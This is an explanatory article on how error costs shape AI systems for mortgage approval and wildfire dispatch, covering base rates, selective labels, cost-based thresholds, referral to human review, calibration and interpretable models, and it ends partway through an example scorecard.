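# AI for high-stakes decisions: how the cost of failure changes the engineering of mortgage approval and wildfire dispatch systems

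## How a loan decision or a fire dispatch differs from a film recommendation

A high-stakes decision is one whose errors do serious harm to people and are hard to undo. Artificial intelligence (AI), broadly meaning software that learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases, now informs many such decisions. US mortgage lenders commonly run applications through an automated underwriting system, which assesses the file and returns a recommendation. In wildfire response, AI scans camera and satellite images for signs of fire, and agencies use the alerts when they decide where to send crews. A wrong output in either setting can lead to a family losing its home. The European Union's AI Act lists both credit scoring and emergency dispatch as high-risk uses.

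Film recommendation, mortgage approval and wildfire dispatch systems use much the same statistics. In each, a model estimates a probability and a person or a program acts on it, but the engineering around that estimate differs. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the quality criteria for an AI application depend heavily on its context, so that software that analyses job applications needs a different assessment from software that inspects car bodies. Researchers disagree about which criteria a high-stakes system must meet. Some ask for a model that a person can read, some for a well-designed team of people and machines, and some for proof of safety before use. Others hold that certain decisions should not be based on prediction at all.

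### Three systems side by side

| Property | Film recommendation | Mortgage decision | Wildfire dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm from one error | A dull evening | A lost house purchase, or a loan that ends in foreclosure | Deaths and burnt homes, or crews on a wasted trip while another fire grows |
| Reversibility | The next page of suggestions puts it right | Partial and slow: the applicant can try again, but the house may have gone, and a foreclosure marks a credit record for years | None once a fire has outgrown the first crews; a wasted trip costs hours |
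| Who bears it | The viewer, and the service if the viewer leaves | The applicant's household; in a default, also the lender or whoever guarantees the loan | Residents and firefighters |
| How often errors show up in the data | Constantly, within seconds or hours | Defaults appear after months or years; wrongly refused applicants almost never appear | False alarms appear within minutes or hours; missed fires appear when somebody else reports them |
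| Time available | A fraction of a second, though nothing depends on it | Minutes to weeks | Minutes |
| Can the affected person refuse the decision? | Yes, by ignoring it | Only by going to another lender, who may use the same software | No |

Whether errors are visible matters as much to an engineer as how much harm they do. A film recommender makes small mistakes that are easy to see, while mortgage underwriting makes large ones, including an entire class that leaves no trace. A missed fire is eventually discovered, but too late to help the people living next to it.

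### How engineers improve a recommender, and why lenders and fire agencies cannot copy them

A streaming service logs what each subscriber watches, abandons and scrolls past. Engineers train a model on those logs to estimate the probability that a subscriber will click on a title, or watch it to the end. The service ranks its catalogue by that estimate, shows the top of the list and logs the response for the next round of training.

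The engineers test a new ranking with an A/B test, in which they show the old ranking to one random group of subscribers and the new ranking to another. Suppose each group has a million people, and 20.0% of the old group start a film that evening, compared with 20.2% of the new group. The standard error of the difference, which is how large a gap chance alone would typically produce, is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000,000), or about 0.06 percentage points. The 0.2-point gap is three and a half times that, so the engineers can be confident by morning that the new ranking is better. If the new ranking had been worse by the same margin, about 2,000 fewer people in its group would have started a film that evening.

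Now suppose that a mortgage lender tests a new approval rule in the same way, and that 2.2% of borrowers default under the new rule instead of 2.0% under the old one. (These figures are invented too.) To reach the same statistical confidence, the lender needs about 120,000 loans in each group. It also has to wait years for the result, because most borrowers who default do so long after they sign. By then, about 240 more households have defaulted than would have under the old rule. Similarly, if a fire agency sent a full response to a random half of its alerts and a reduced response to the rest, it would be letting some fires grow to learn which rule was better.

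Credit card issuers have long tested approval rules on real applicants, since a low credit limit caps what either side can lose. A mortgage has no comparable low-stakes version. Developers of high-stakes systems therefore test a model on past records instead, or run it alongside the existing process without acting on its output. However, past records contain only the outcomes that earlier decisions allowed.

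A single bad suggestion from a recommender does almost no harm, but a ranking that steers hundreds of millions of people towards whatever holds their attention can do damage that doesn't show up in per-click measures. In 2022 a London coroner found that online material about self-harm and depression had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, who was 14, and that platforms' algorithms had selected some of it without her requesting it. A viewer can ignore one film, but that freedom is weak protection against a pattern of suggestions over months. Lending and firefighting differ from recommendation because a single decision in those fields can do serious harm by itself.

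### A US mortgage application in 2026

Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, which frees the lenders' money for new loans. It guarantees an estimated 25% of US single-family mortgage debt, HousingWire reported. Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report* states that a "substantial majority" of its single-family loans go through its own automated underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter (DU). A lender who wants to sell a loan to Fannie Mae has to meet its standards, so software that the lender neither built nor controls strongly influences what the lender offers.

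Fannie Mae's *General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to enter the loan application and obtain a credit report before submitting the case. DU then evaluates two groups of factors, listed in Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025). From the credit report it takes the length of the applicant's credit history, late payments and how recent and severe they were, use of credit cards, bankruptcies and foreclosures, and recent applications for credit. It excludes medical debts in collection. The factors from the application include the size of the loan relative to the property's value, the savings that will remain after closing, the ratio of debts to income, the type of property, and whether the buyer will live there. Strengths such as a large down payment can offset other risks. Lenders can also supply twelve months of bank records, which DU checks for steady rent payments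 and sound cash management. Fannie Mae describes this evidence as a positive supplement to the assessment.

DU returns one of four recommendations, which Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter (DU)* chapter names as follows:

- Approve/Eligible: the credit risk is acceptable and Fannie Mae will buy the loan, subject to the conditions in DU's report.
- Approve/Ineligible: the loan breaks a product rule, or its combination of features falls outside what Fannie Mae currently wants to buy. The lender must judge whether the reason adds to the credit risk.
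- Refer with Caution: the risk is higher than Fannie Mae accepts for loans that come through DU.
- Out of Scope: DU cannot assess this kind of loan.

In decision systems, referral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. Refer with Caution is a referral with an unfavourable verdict. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) told lenders to check the data for errors and look for extenuating circumstances behind a bad credit record. If a second submission brought the same result, the lender could underwrite the loan by hand, provided the loan product allowed it.

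The lender decides whether to approve or decline the loan. Fannie Mae requires lenders to use "prudent underwriting judgment", to look for contradictory or damaging information that DU did not analyse, and to depart from DU's recommendation when that information justifies it. For example, the lender must catch a foreclosure that appears on the credit report but that DU failed to detect. Fannie Mae also makes the lender solely responsible for ensuring that the loan complies with the law, which DU does not check.

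The amount of human judgement in the lender's step varies widely. In a 2026 WTOP article, the online lender Better put its median decision time at two minutes and 24 seconds. In the same article, Brian Grzebin, who runs mortgage banking at Univest Bank and Trust, described using AI to summarise complicated tax returns, after which "a human is making the decision." In April 2026, Fannie Mae issued a governance framework for lenders' use of AI and machine learning.

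#### The end of the minimum credit score

Until November 2025, an application also had to meet a minimum credit score, the three-digit number that scoring companies compute from credit bureau data. A single borrower needed a score of at least 620, and joint borrowers needed an average of at least 620. For cases created on or after 16 November, Fannie Mae replaced this requirement with a minimum standard based on DU's own evaluation of credit risk (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update*, 2025). Lenders must still request scores, and loans they sell to Fannie Mae must still include one.

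The change was small. DU had not used credit scores to assess risk since 2000, according to Fannie Mae's *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), so the 620 rule decided only who could enter the assessment. Fannie Mae predicted in *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* that the change would have a negligible effect on the number of Approve/Eligible results.

It did change the nature of the cut-off. A decision threshold is the estimated probability at which a system switches from one action to another, and DU's minimum standard works as one. Applicants could compare their scores with 620, but they have no comparable way to check their files against a proprietary standard that Fannie Mae can change. In June 2026, Fannie Mae modified the standard and, in *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026), forecast a "moderate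 reduction" in Approve/Eligible recommendations without publishing the level. In September, it gave outsiders a little more information by publishing historical data for the Fannie Score, its own measure of credit history inside DU.

#### Did Fannie Mae add machine learning in January 2026?

The article that WTOP carried also stated that Fannie Mae had added machine-learning models to DU in January 2026, but Fannie Mae's own documents do not confirm this. That month's DU update, described in the company's *DU for Government Loans Integration Impact Memo* (2026), dealt with changes to loans backed by the Federal Housing Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1* (2026), dated 28 January, covers rental income from secondary units, renovation loans, manufactured homes and similar matters, for a version that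 went live in March. Those notes do not mention machine learning, nor do the June notes or the July text of *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 September Update* (2026).

The claim is therefore unconfirmed, though these documents cannot disprove it, because Fannie Mae does not name its modelling technique in any of them. The article's description of the older software as algorithms that merely checked whether an application met certain criteria is harder to defend. Fannie Mae dates its own risk model to 2000 and describes it as "modeled directly on our loans", so DU has been a learning system, in the broad sense of learning from past data, for a quarter of a century. An outsider cannot tell whether the model is a simple points table or something far more complicated.

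In place of live experiments, Fannie Mae tests the DU 12.0 model with two kinds of measure, which Schwartz and Threadgill (2024) describe in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*. Rank-order performance is how well the model rates loans that later go bad as riskier than loans that do not. Accuracy is how well it predicts the number of loans in a given set that will go bad. They report a 14% relative gain over the previous version on their main rank-order measure and an improvement of about 4.5 times on their main accuracy measure. These are a company's figures about its own product, and the paper does not define the measures precisely enough for anyone else to reproduce the results.

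Repayment data takes much longer to arrive than the day a streaming service waits for viewing data, so Fannie Mae has repeatedly had to adjust DU without it. According to the same paper, it did so in April 2020 because of the pandemic's economic uncertainty, and again in early 2023 because it expected the housing market to keep cooling.

### From a report of smoke to the first crews

A wildfire response starts with a report from an emergency caller, a ridge camera that records smoke, or a satellite sensor that detects heat. If the report is doubtful, a dispatcher or analyst looks at the live camera image, tries a second camera to fix the position, and checks for harmless explanations such as a planned burn, dust or fog. Dispatchers may skip this step if a call is convincing, since crews can verify the fire when they arrive.

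Dispatchers usually follow a plan that the agencies wrote before the fire season. The plan divides their territory into zones and lists which engines, hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft should go to a new fire in each zone at each level of fire danger. The dispatcher finds the fire's location, checks the day's danger level and sends what the plan lists, so the same report of smoke gets a much larger response on a hot, windy afternoon than on a damp morning. A computer may look up the list, but it follows fixed rules and predicts nothing about the particular fire.

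The initial attack consists of the crews, engines and aircraft sent to a fire first. The first officer to arrive reports the fire's size and behaviour, then asks for more help or sends some of the responders back. An excessive response is therefore fairly easy to correct, but one that was too small or too late leaves a larger fire to fight.

AI is used mainly in the early steps of this chain. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, said AI is already routine in detection, monitoring, sharing information and transferring data. He said it helps staff sort satellite data and "separate noise from reality". Dispatchers and fire officers still handle the later steps, and Fallon said officials remain in control of strategy and action. One reason he gave was that a model's data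 might not show that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles and will need help to get out.

Prediction may eventually also help divide scarce crews among several fires at once, a harder problem than responding to a single new fire. Falconer describes a method for this developed by Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and his colleagues. It forecasts how each fire would develop under different levels of suppression, up to two weeks ahead, and then uses a mathematical model to recommend an allocation. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when Falconer wrote, and Fallon said of how much such research will help, "I don't think we know yet to what degree".

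### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A lender can make a wrongful denial, refusing someone who would have repaid, or a bad approval, lending to someone who defaults. A fire detection system can give a false alarm when there is no fire, or it can give no alert for a real one, which is a missed fire. Whether a fire counts as missed also depends on timing, because an alert that comes half an hour after the first phone call does little more good than no alert.

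The number of errors of each kind that a system makes depends on the quality of its model and on the base rate, which is how common the event is among the cases the system sees. US agencies recorded 77,850 wildfires in 2025, according to Falconer. That is about 213 a day across the whole country, so almost every camera image shows no new fire.

Take an invented network of 1,000 cameras that each produce one image a minute, or 1.44 million images a day, of which 200 show smoke from a new fire. Let the detector raise an alert on 95% of the images with smoke and on only 0.1% of the images without. It then raises 190 correct alerts and about 1,440 false ones. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real events that trigger an alert and *f* the share of non-events that do, then:

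P(fire | alert) = *s b* / (*s b* + *f* (1 − *b*))

In this example, only about 12% of alerts are real fires. Even though the detector correctly ignores 99.9% of empty images, it produces seven or eight false alarms for each true one. Raising the sensitivity *s* to 100% leaves the share of real fires at about 12%, while halving the false-alarm rate *f* raises it to 21%. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into reducing false alarms, for example by requiring smoke to persist over several frames, and agencies have a person check alerts before sending engines. The base rate also changes with the weather, so an alert is more likely to be a real fire on a dry, windy day than after a week of rain.

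Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 mortgage applicants would default, and that a model flags 80% of those 20 along with 10% of the 980 who would repay. A lender that refuses everyone the model flags turns away 114 people, of whom 16 would have defaulted and 98 would have repaid, so about 86% of its refusals are wrongful denials. The model classifies about 90% of applicants correctly, but approving everyone would be correct for 98%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the event is rare and the two errors do different kinds of harm.

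### Outcomes that nobody observes

The lender in that example would never see the number 98. It refused those people, so its records can't show that they would have repaid. Statisticians call outcomes selective labels when they are known only for the cases acted on, such as approved applicants. The lender wants the probability of repayment given what the file contains, P(repay | *x*), but it can estimate only P(repay | *x*, approved) from its data. The two are equal only if the approval carried no information about the applicant's chance of repaying beyond what is in the file.

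Underwriters often relied on information that wasn't in the file. One may have approved an applicant with a poor record because she explained a spell of illness convincingly, and refused another whose file looked the same. The approved borrowers with poor records then repay better than the refused ones would have, so a model that learns from them will be too optimistic about such files in general. A model can also be too pessimistic. If lenders rarely approved a certain kind of applicant, the model has few repayment records to learn from. If it then underestimates how likely these applicants are to repay, the error can persist because nobody makes the loans that would correct it.

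DU's treatment of student debt shows how hard the problem is to rule out. Schwartz and Threadgill found that borrowers with a meaningful share of student debt performed better than similar borrowers with none, so DU 12.0 gives more of the first group a favourable recommendation. They compared loans with credit scores between 720 and 760 and similar down payments and debt ratios. That is a sensible precaution, but the comparison included only approved loans. If past underwriters approved student debtors only when something else about them was reassuring, that selection would partly explain the good record, and the record would be weaker evidence about the student debtors they rejected.

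Lenders can get some evidence of how refused applicants would have repaid. They can check credit bureau data for those who borrowed elsewhere, and Fannie Mae can observe the loans that lenders underwrote by hand after a Refer with Caution, although underwriters chose which of those to approve. Approving a random few of the applicants whom the model would refuse would avoid this selection bias. A streaming service, which also learns only about the films it shows, does the equivalent all the time because recommending an unlikely title does almost no harm. When a lender does it, the lender loses money on the loans that default, and some borrowers lose their homes.

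In wildfire detection, the gap in the data is narrower. Fires that the cameras miss are usually discovered anyway, and only small ones that go out unnoticed are never recorded. The gap widens again after dispatch, because the records show only how each fire burned under the response it received. Agencies send more crews to fires that look dangerous, so heavy responses are correlated with large fires, and a carelessly built model could treat crews as a cause of fire growth. Any system that forecasts a fire's course under different levels of suppression, as Boussioux's does, has to estimate what would have happened under responses that nobody sent. It has the least data on the most destructive fires. Falconer reports that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, has warned that limited data on rare events can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires.

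## How the cost of an error sets the decision rule

A lender who estimates that an applicant has an 8% chance of defaulting still needs to know what a default would cost and what a good loan would earn before deciding whether to approve the loan. The calculation that combines these amounts with the probability is short, and anyone who takes a position on high-stakes AI has to address it, including people who reject some of the amounts.

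### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant defaults, *G* the gain on a loan that the borrower repays, and *L* the loss on a default. If the lender refuses, it neither gains nor loses. If it approves, its average result is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is above zero only when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the lender gains 6,000 dollars when a loan is repaid and loses 60,000 when it defaults (invented amounts, like the other costs below), the threshold is 6,000 / 66,000, or 9.1%. At a default probability of 8%, the lender gains 720 dollars on average by approving the loan, and at 10% it loses 600.

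Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For a yes-or-no decision, this means acting when the probability of the event reaches

*p*\* = *C*(false positive) / (*C*(false positive) + *C*(false negative))

A false positive is acting on an event that does not happen, and a false negative is failing to act on one that does. The cost *C* of each error is the extra cost compared with the correct decision. For a lender worried about default, acting means refusing the loan, so a wrongful denial is a false positive and costs *G*, while a bad approval is a false negative and costs *L*. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. The costs need not be in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

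Cost tables are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticised the one published with a widely used set of German credit records, which assigned a cost of 5 to approving a bad customer, 1 to refusing a good one and zero to either correct decision. Refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not they would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The error does not change the threshold, which is one in six either way, but it misstates how much money one policy makes compared with another. A lender that counted the 6,000 dollars twice, as income from approving a good borrower and again as a cost of refusing one, would raise its limit from 9.1% to nearly 17%.

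The amounts can also vary between cases. A large down payment reduces what the lender loses in a foreclosure. If it cut the loss to 20,000 dollars, the limit for that applicant would rise to 23%.

### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Standard learning algorithms maximize the share of correct classifications. Elkan points out that this amounts to a 50% threshold. A lender that used it would approve an applicant with a 40% chance of default and lose $20,400 on average.

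In the earlier example of 1,000 mortgage applicants, refusing the 114 people the model flagged lowers accuracy from 98% to about 90%. But it avoids $960,000 in losses on the 16 who would have defaulted and gives up $588,000 in gains on the 98 who would have repaid, so the less accurate policy leaves the lender $372,000 better off.

Researchers still report accuracy more than any other measure. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences by the measures they reported. Accuracy was the most reported measure at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability. They also prove that ranking models by accuracy is the same as ranking them by cost if false positives and false negatives are assumed to be equally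 costly. That assumption is reasonable for sorting photographs but rarely for approving mortgages or dispatching fire crews.

### Whose costs count

So far, the mortgage example has included only the lender's money. Suppose a household gains $14,000 in value from a good loan and loses $40,000 in a foreclosure. The table compares three ways of counting gains and losses, using the same model and the same 114 flagged applicants.

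| What counts | Gain on a good loan | Loss on a default | Refuse above | Effect of refusing the 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender only | $6,000 | $60,000 | 9.1% | $372,000 better |
| Lender, plus the household's gain | $20,000 | $60,000 | 25% | $1,000,000 worse |
| Lender, plus the household's gain and loss | $20,000 | $100,000 | 16.7% | $360,000 worse |

About 14% of the flagged group would default. That rate is too high if only the lender's interests count, but acceptable if the household's interests also count in full. A better model would not settle which row is right, because the rows differ in whose money they include. The second row, which counts the household's gain but ignores its loss, is hard to defend, though a housing policy judged by the number of new homeowners comes close to it.

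A lender that adopted the rule in the third row would lose an average of 3,900 dollars on an applicant with a 15% chance of default, while the household would gain an average of 5,900. Together they gain 2,000 dollars, but a private lender has no reason to make that loan unless somebody covers its loss, for instance through a government guarantee or a higher interest rate.

### Sending an engine

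If sending an engine costs $2,000 and its prompt arrival at a real fire prevents a $500,000 loss, then a dispatcher should send one whenever *p* × $500,000 is more than $2,000, where *p* is the probability of a fire. The threshold is therefore 0.4%, or one real fire in 250 trips.

However, this calculation leaves out the risk that a second fire starts in the engine's own district while it is away. Suppose the chance of that is 2%, and the slower response would add 300,000 dollars of damage. The expected cost is 6,000 dollars, three times the cost of the trip, and the threshold rises to 1.6%. On a hot, windy afternoon the chance of a second fire might be 20%, which would raise the threshold to 12.4%. Bad weather also makes fires more destructive, but if it doubled the losses from both fires, the threshold would hardly change, because nearly all of it comes from the risk of a second fire, and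 doubling both losses leaves that part unchanged.

When there are more reports than engines, a fixed threshold stops working, because whether one report gets an engine depends on the others. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that a person can take one at a time from decisions that share a fixed quota, such as intensive-care beds. Dispatch on a bad day involves a shared quota. The agency has to rank the reports by the loss an engine would prevent at each, so a 5% chance of a fire beside a town with $5 million at stake comes ahead of a 30% chance on a remote ridge with $500,000 at stake.

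### The alarm load

ALERTCalifornia, a camera network run from the University of California San Diego, alerted Cal Fire, the state fire agency, to 3,600 fires in 2025, or about ten a day, according to the agency's Phillip SeLegue in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*. Sources differ on the number of cameras. The same article gives more than 1,200, OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026) gives some 1,240 AI-enabled cameras, and StateScoop reported 1,260 cameras, of which 915 had AI.

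Software that checked 1,200 cameras once a minute would process 1,728,000 images a day. At the earlier example's false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,728 false alarms a day, compared with roughly ten real fires. To raise no more false alarms than there are real fires, it could misjudge only about one image in 170,000.

These are round numbers, and the true load could be higher or lower. FireRescue1 reports that the cameras take 12 photos in every two-minute turn, six times the rate assumed here. But a single cloud of dust can trigger a run of alerts from one camera, which software can merge into one. Government Technology reported that the system cannot always tell smoke from dust storms or clouds, and that its developers had to train it to ignore steam from the Geysers geothermal fields in Sonoma County.

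With ten real fires among 1,738 alerts, each alert has about a 0.6% chance of being real. That is above the 0.4% threshold, so the simple dispatch rule would send an engine to every one, costing $3.5 million a day. No agency has that many engines to spare. Having someone look at each picture is far cheaper. At thirty seconds an alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 14.5 hours of staff time, or about 40 minutes at each of Cal Fire's 21 command centres. SeLegue told the Santa Barbara Independent, in *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*, that trained staff review every alert.

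### When to refer a case to a person

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that a system should refer a case when the expected cost of the best automatic decision is higher than the cost of referral. If each type of error costs 1 and a referral costs 0.2, the system refers every case whose probability of being positive is between 20% and 80%, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out.

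Mortgage errors have unequal costs, so the band of applicants referred for review is lopsided. Suppose a review costs 300 dollars and the reviewer is always right. Let *p* be the applicant's probability of default. If the system would approve the applicant, the review prevents an expected loss of *p* × 60,000 dollars, which is more than 300 when *p* is above 0.5%. If the system would refuse the applicant, the review recovers an expected gain of (1 − *p*) × 6,000 dollars, which is more than 300 when *p* is below 95%. The lender should therefore refer everyone between 0.5% and 95%. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of this result. The band narrows as reviews get more expensive, and it closes when a review costs about 5,450 dollars.

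A reviewer who removes half of the expected error cost is worth 300 dollars between 1% and 90%. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, instead model the reviewer as getting a fixed share of all cases wrong. With an assumed error rate of 5%, the band in the mortgage example runs from about 1% to 62%. Above that, occasional mistaken approvals of hopeless applications cost more than the reviewer saves by approving good ones that would otherwise be rejected. The upper limit therefore depends heavily on what kind of mistakes reviewers make, while the lower limit hardly changes.

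In dispatch, checking an alert takes time as well as money. Suppose a check costs 2 dollars of staff time and the delay adds 5,000 dollars of damage if the fire is real. An alert is then worth checking if its probability of being a fire is between a few in a million and about 29%. Above that, the dispatcher should send the engine at once, which fits the practice of skipping verification when a caller is convincing.

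Chow's rule catches only cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection and distinguishes it from novelty rejection, where a case is too unlike the training data for the model to be trusted. A model can give a confident prediction for an unfamiliar case, so novelty needs its own test, often a filter that runs before the model. Fannie Mae's software similarly returns an Out of Scope result for loans it cannot assess.

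The rule also fails to catch confident mistakes. Cui and colleagues compare two classifiers with identical accuracy. Each rates one negative case too highly, the first at 70% and the second at 80%. Under the costs in their worked example, the system refers cases rated between 5% and 80% to a person and acts automatically at 80% or above, so it would refer the first classifier's mistake but act on the second's.

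### Probabilities that mean what they say

The thresholds work only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8% of the applicants given an 8% chance of default do default. If 12% default, the lender loses an average of 1,920 dollars on each of these loans instead of gaining the expected 720. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule also no longer gives the best trade-off between wrong decisions and referrals.

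*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that engineers can reset a calibrated model's threshold for new costs or a new base rate without retraining the model. Elkan derived the correction for the base rate, which multiplies each applicant's odds of default, *p* / (1 − *p*), by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If the share of applicants who default rises from 2% to 4%, an applicant whose estimated risk was 8% moves to 15% and crosses the lender's limit. The correction assumes that the new defaulters resemble the old ones, which is doubtful in a recession, when people with sound records lose their jobs.

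Because of selective labels, a lender can check calibration only on loans it made and has no evidence about applicants beyond its risk limit. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) also stresses that calibration is a property of averages. If half of the applicants rated at an 8% risk of default have a true risk of 2% and the other half have a true risk of 14%, the rating is calibrated, but the lender still approves many people it would refuse if it could tell them apart.

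Engineers often build the costs of errors into training by penalising one kind of error more heavily than the other. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays, treating a missed pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They trained one model with that weighting and another without it, then adjusted the second model's predictions for the costs. Scored with the same 99-to-1 weighting, the second approach did better at every stage of training and in every run. It also did better on a standard set of images of everyday objects. They argue that heavy weighting pushes all the predictions towards pneumonia, so the model gains less from learning to tell one X-ray from another. Elkan had also recommended adjusting after training in 2001, arguing that changing the balance of the training examples had little effect on the methods then in use. The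 new evidence covers two applications, neither of them lending or firefighting. Regardless of these results, adjusting afterwards keeps the costs in one visible place where people can question them.

A method that guarantees a low overall error rate can still be wrong about most rare events. Conformal prediction, for example, gives each case a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, say 90%, and the system can refer any case whose set does not contain exactly one answer. If only 2% of applicants default, a system can meet the 90% target with sets that contain the true answer for 92% of those who repay and none of those who default. Singh and colleagues tested the method on 15 public data sets, including one on credit card defaults in Taiwan, and found that in the worst cases the sets contained the true answer for less than 1% of the rare class. Setting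 the guarantee separately for each class raised that share by an average of 62 percentage points.

### Averages and rare disasters

The 500,000 dollars in the dispatch example is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that a prompt engine prevents 50,000 dollars of damage in 999 fires out of 1,000, and 450 million dollars in the remaining one, which would otherwise reach a town. The average is about 500,000 dollars, and 90% of it comes from that one fire. An agency that estimates the average from its last 500 fires has a 61% chance of having seen no such disaster. Without one in its data, it would estimate the loss at 50,000 dollars and set the threshold at 4%, ten times too high. Most agencies have far too few cases to establish how often such a rare disaster happens.

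Even a correct expected value treats a certain loss of $500,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500 million as equally bad. Cui and colleagues object to expected values because such measures are risk-neutral and give no extra weight to rare catastrophes. A town destroyed by one fire cannot offset that loss with the many fires that did little damage. Lenders face a milder version of the problem because defaults cluster. When house prices fall across a region, many borrowers default together and each repossessed house sells for less, so a threshold based on losses in calm years lets through too many risky loans.

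### Can harm have a price?

The examples count a foreclosure as a $40,000 loss to a household and put a dollar figure on fires that may kill people. Many people object that money cannot measure such things. A family that loses its home may also lose its neighbours and its children's school, and a benefit to another household does not make up for that. Adding gains and losses together also hides who bears the losses, since a rule can raise the total benefit while placing the losses on a few people who never agreed to them.

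The usual reply is that every threshold implies a price, even if nobody names one. An agency that pays 2,000 dollars for a dispatch and sends an engine only above a 5% chance of fire is acting as if sending an engine promptly to a fire prevents 40,000 dollars of damage. Flores and colleagues make the same point about prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may kill and a false alarm can lead to needless treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. They argue that judging a screening test by its accuracy treats erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death and ignores differences in how patients would weigh the two.

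The reply is arithmetically correct but answers only part of the objection. Calculating the price that a rule implies does not show that anyone has the right to impose the rule. An agency might send an engine to every report near an occupied house because it believes residents are entitled to one. An economist could later work out the price this policy implies, but that price played no part in the decision. Still, the agency can run out of engines and have to choose which house waits. Implied prices are most useful as a check on consistency. If the threshold in one valley implies a loss of $40,000 and the threshold in a similar valley implies $4 million, the agency should be able to explain the difference, whatever it thinks about pricing homes.

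Writing the trade-off down also helps. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), guidance that grew out of a US national security commission, treats how a system encodes its objectives and trade-offs as part of keeping it consistent with democratic values and the law.

People who disagree about the exact cost of an error can often agree on a range. Flores and colleagues propose scoring a model only over the thresholds that someone could reasonably defend, instead of at one fixed threshold or across every possible one. In the mortgage example, that range runs from 9.1% to 25%. An applicant at 5% is approved and one at 30% is refused under all three ways of counting losses, so the argument over whose losses matter affects only applicants within the range.

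## The view that people must be able to read the model

A lender can publish its threshold and still be unable to explain why its model gave one applicant an 8% chance of default and another 16%. Some researchers think lenders should not use such a model for high-stakes decisions. They want an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

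### Rudin's case

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Fannie Mae's underwriting software is a black box at least because it is secret. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, while people reported that their cars were covered in ash. Because BreezoMeter's model was proprietary, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

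The usual remedy for an opaque model is an after-the-fact explanation, in which a second method approximates why the model gave an output. Rudin objects that the approximation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one could replace the original model. If an explanation method agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a mortgage applicant cannot tell whether her explanation is one of the wrong ones.

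An explanation can reproduce every output of a model and still use different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only other inputs that are correlated with race, but in a nonlinear way that the journalists' model could not capture.

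She also considers the people who work with the model. A loan officer may know that an illness caused a run of late payments. With a readable model, the officer can see how heavily those payments counted and judge how much to adjust. Long input lists also make typing errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of files contain at least one mistake. With five inputs, about 5% do.

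Rudin suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She concedes that readable models take more skill and computing time to build, and that companies earn money from secret ones.

### A scorecard with five factors

Lenders have used points-based scorecards for decades. This one is invented, and more points mean a safer applicant.

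| Factor | Best band | Middle band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 30 | One: 18 | Two or more: 5 |
| Debts as a share of income | Under 30%: 20 | 30–43%: 12 | Over 43%: 4 |
| Down payment | 20% or more: 20 | 10–20%: 12 | Under 10%: 5 |
| Savings after closing, in monthly payments | Six or more: 15 | Two to six: 9 | Under two: 2 |
| Length of credit history | Ten years or more: 15 | Three to ten: 10 | Under three: 4 |

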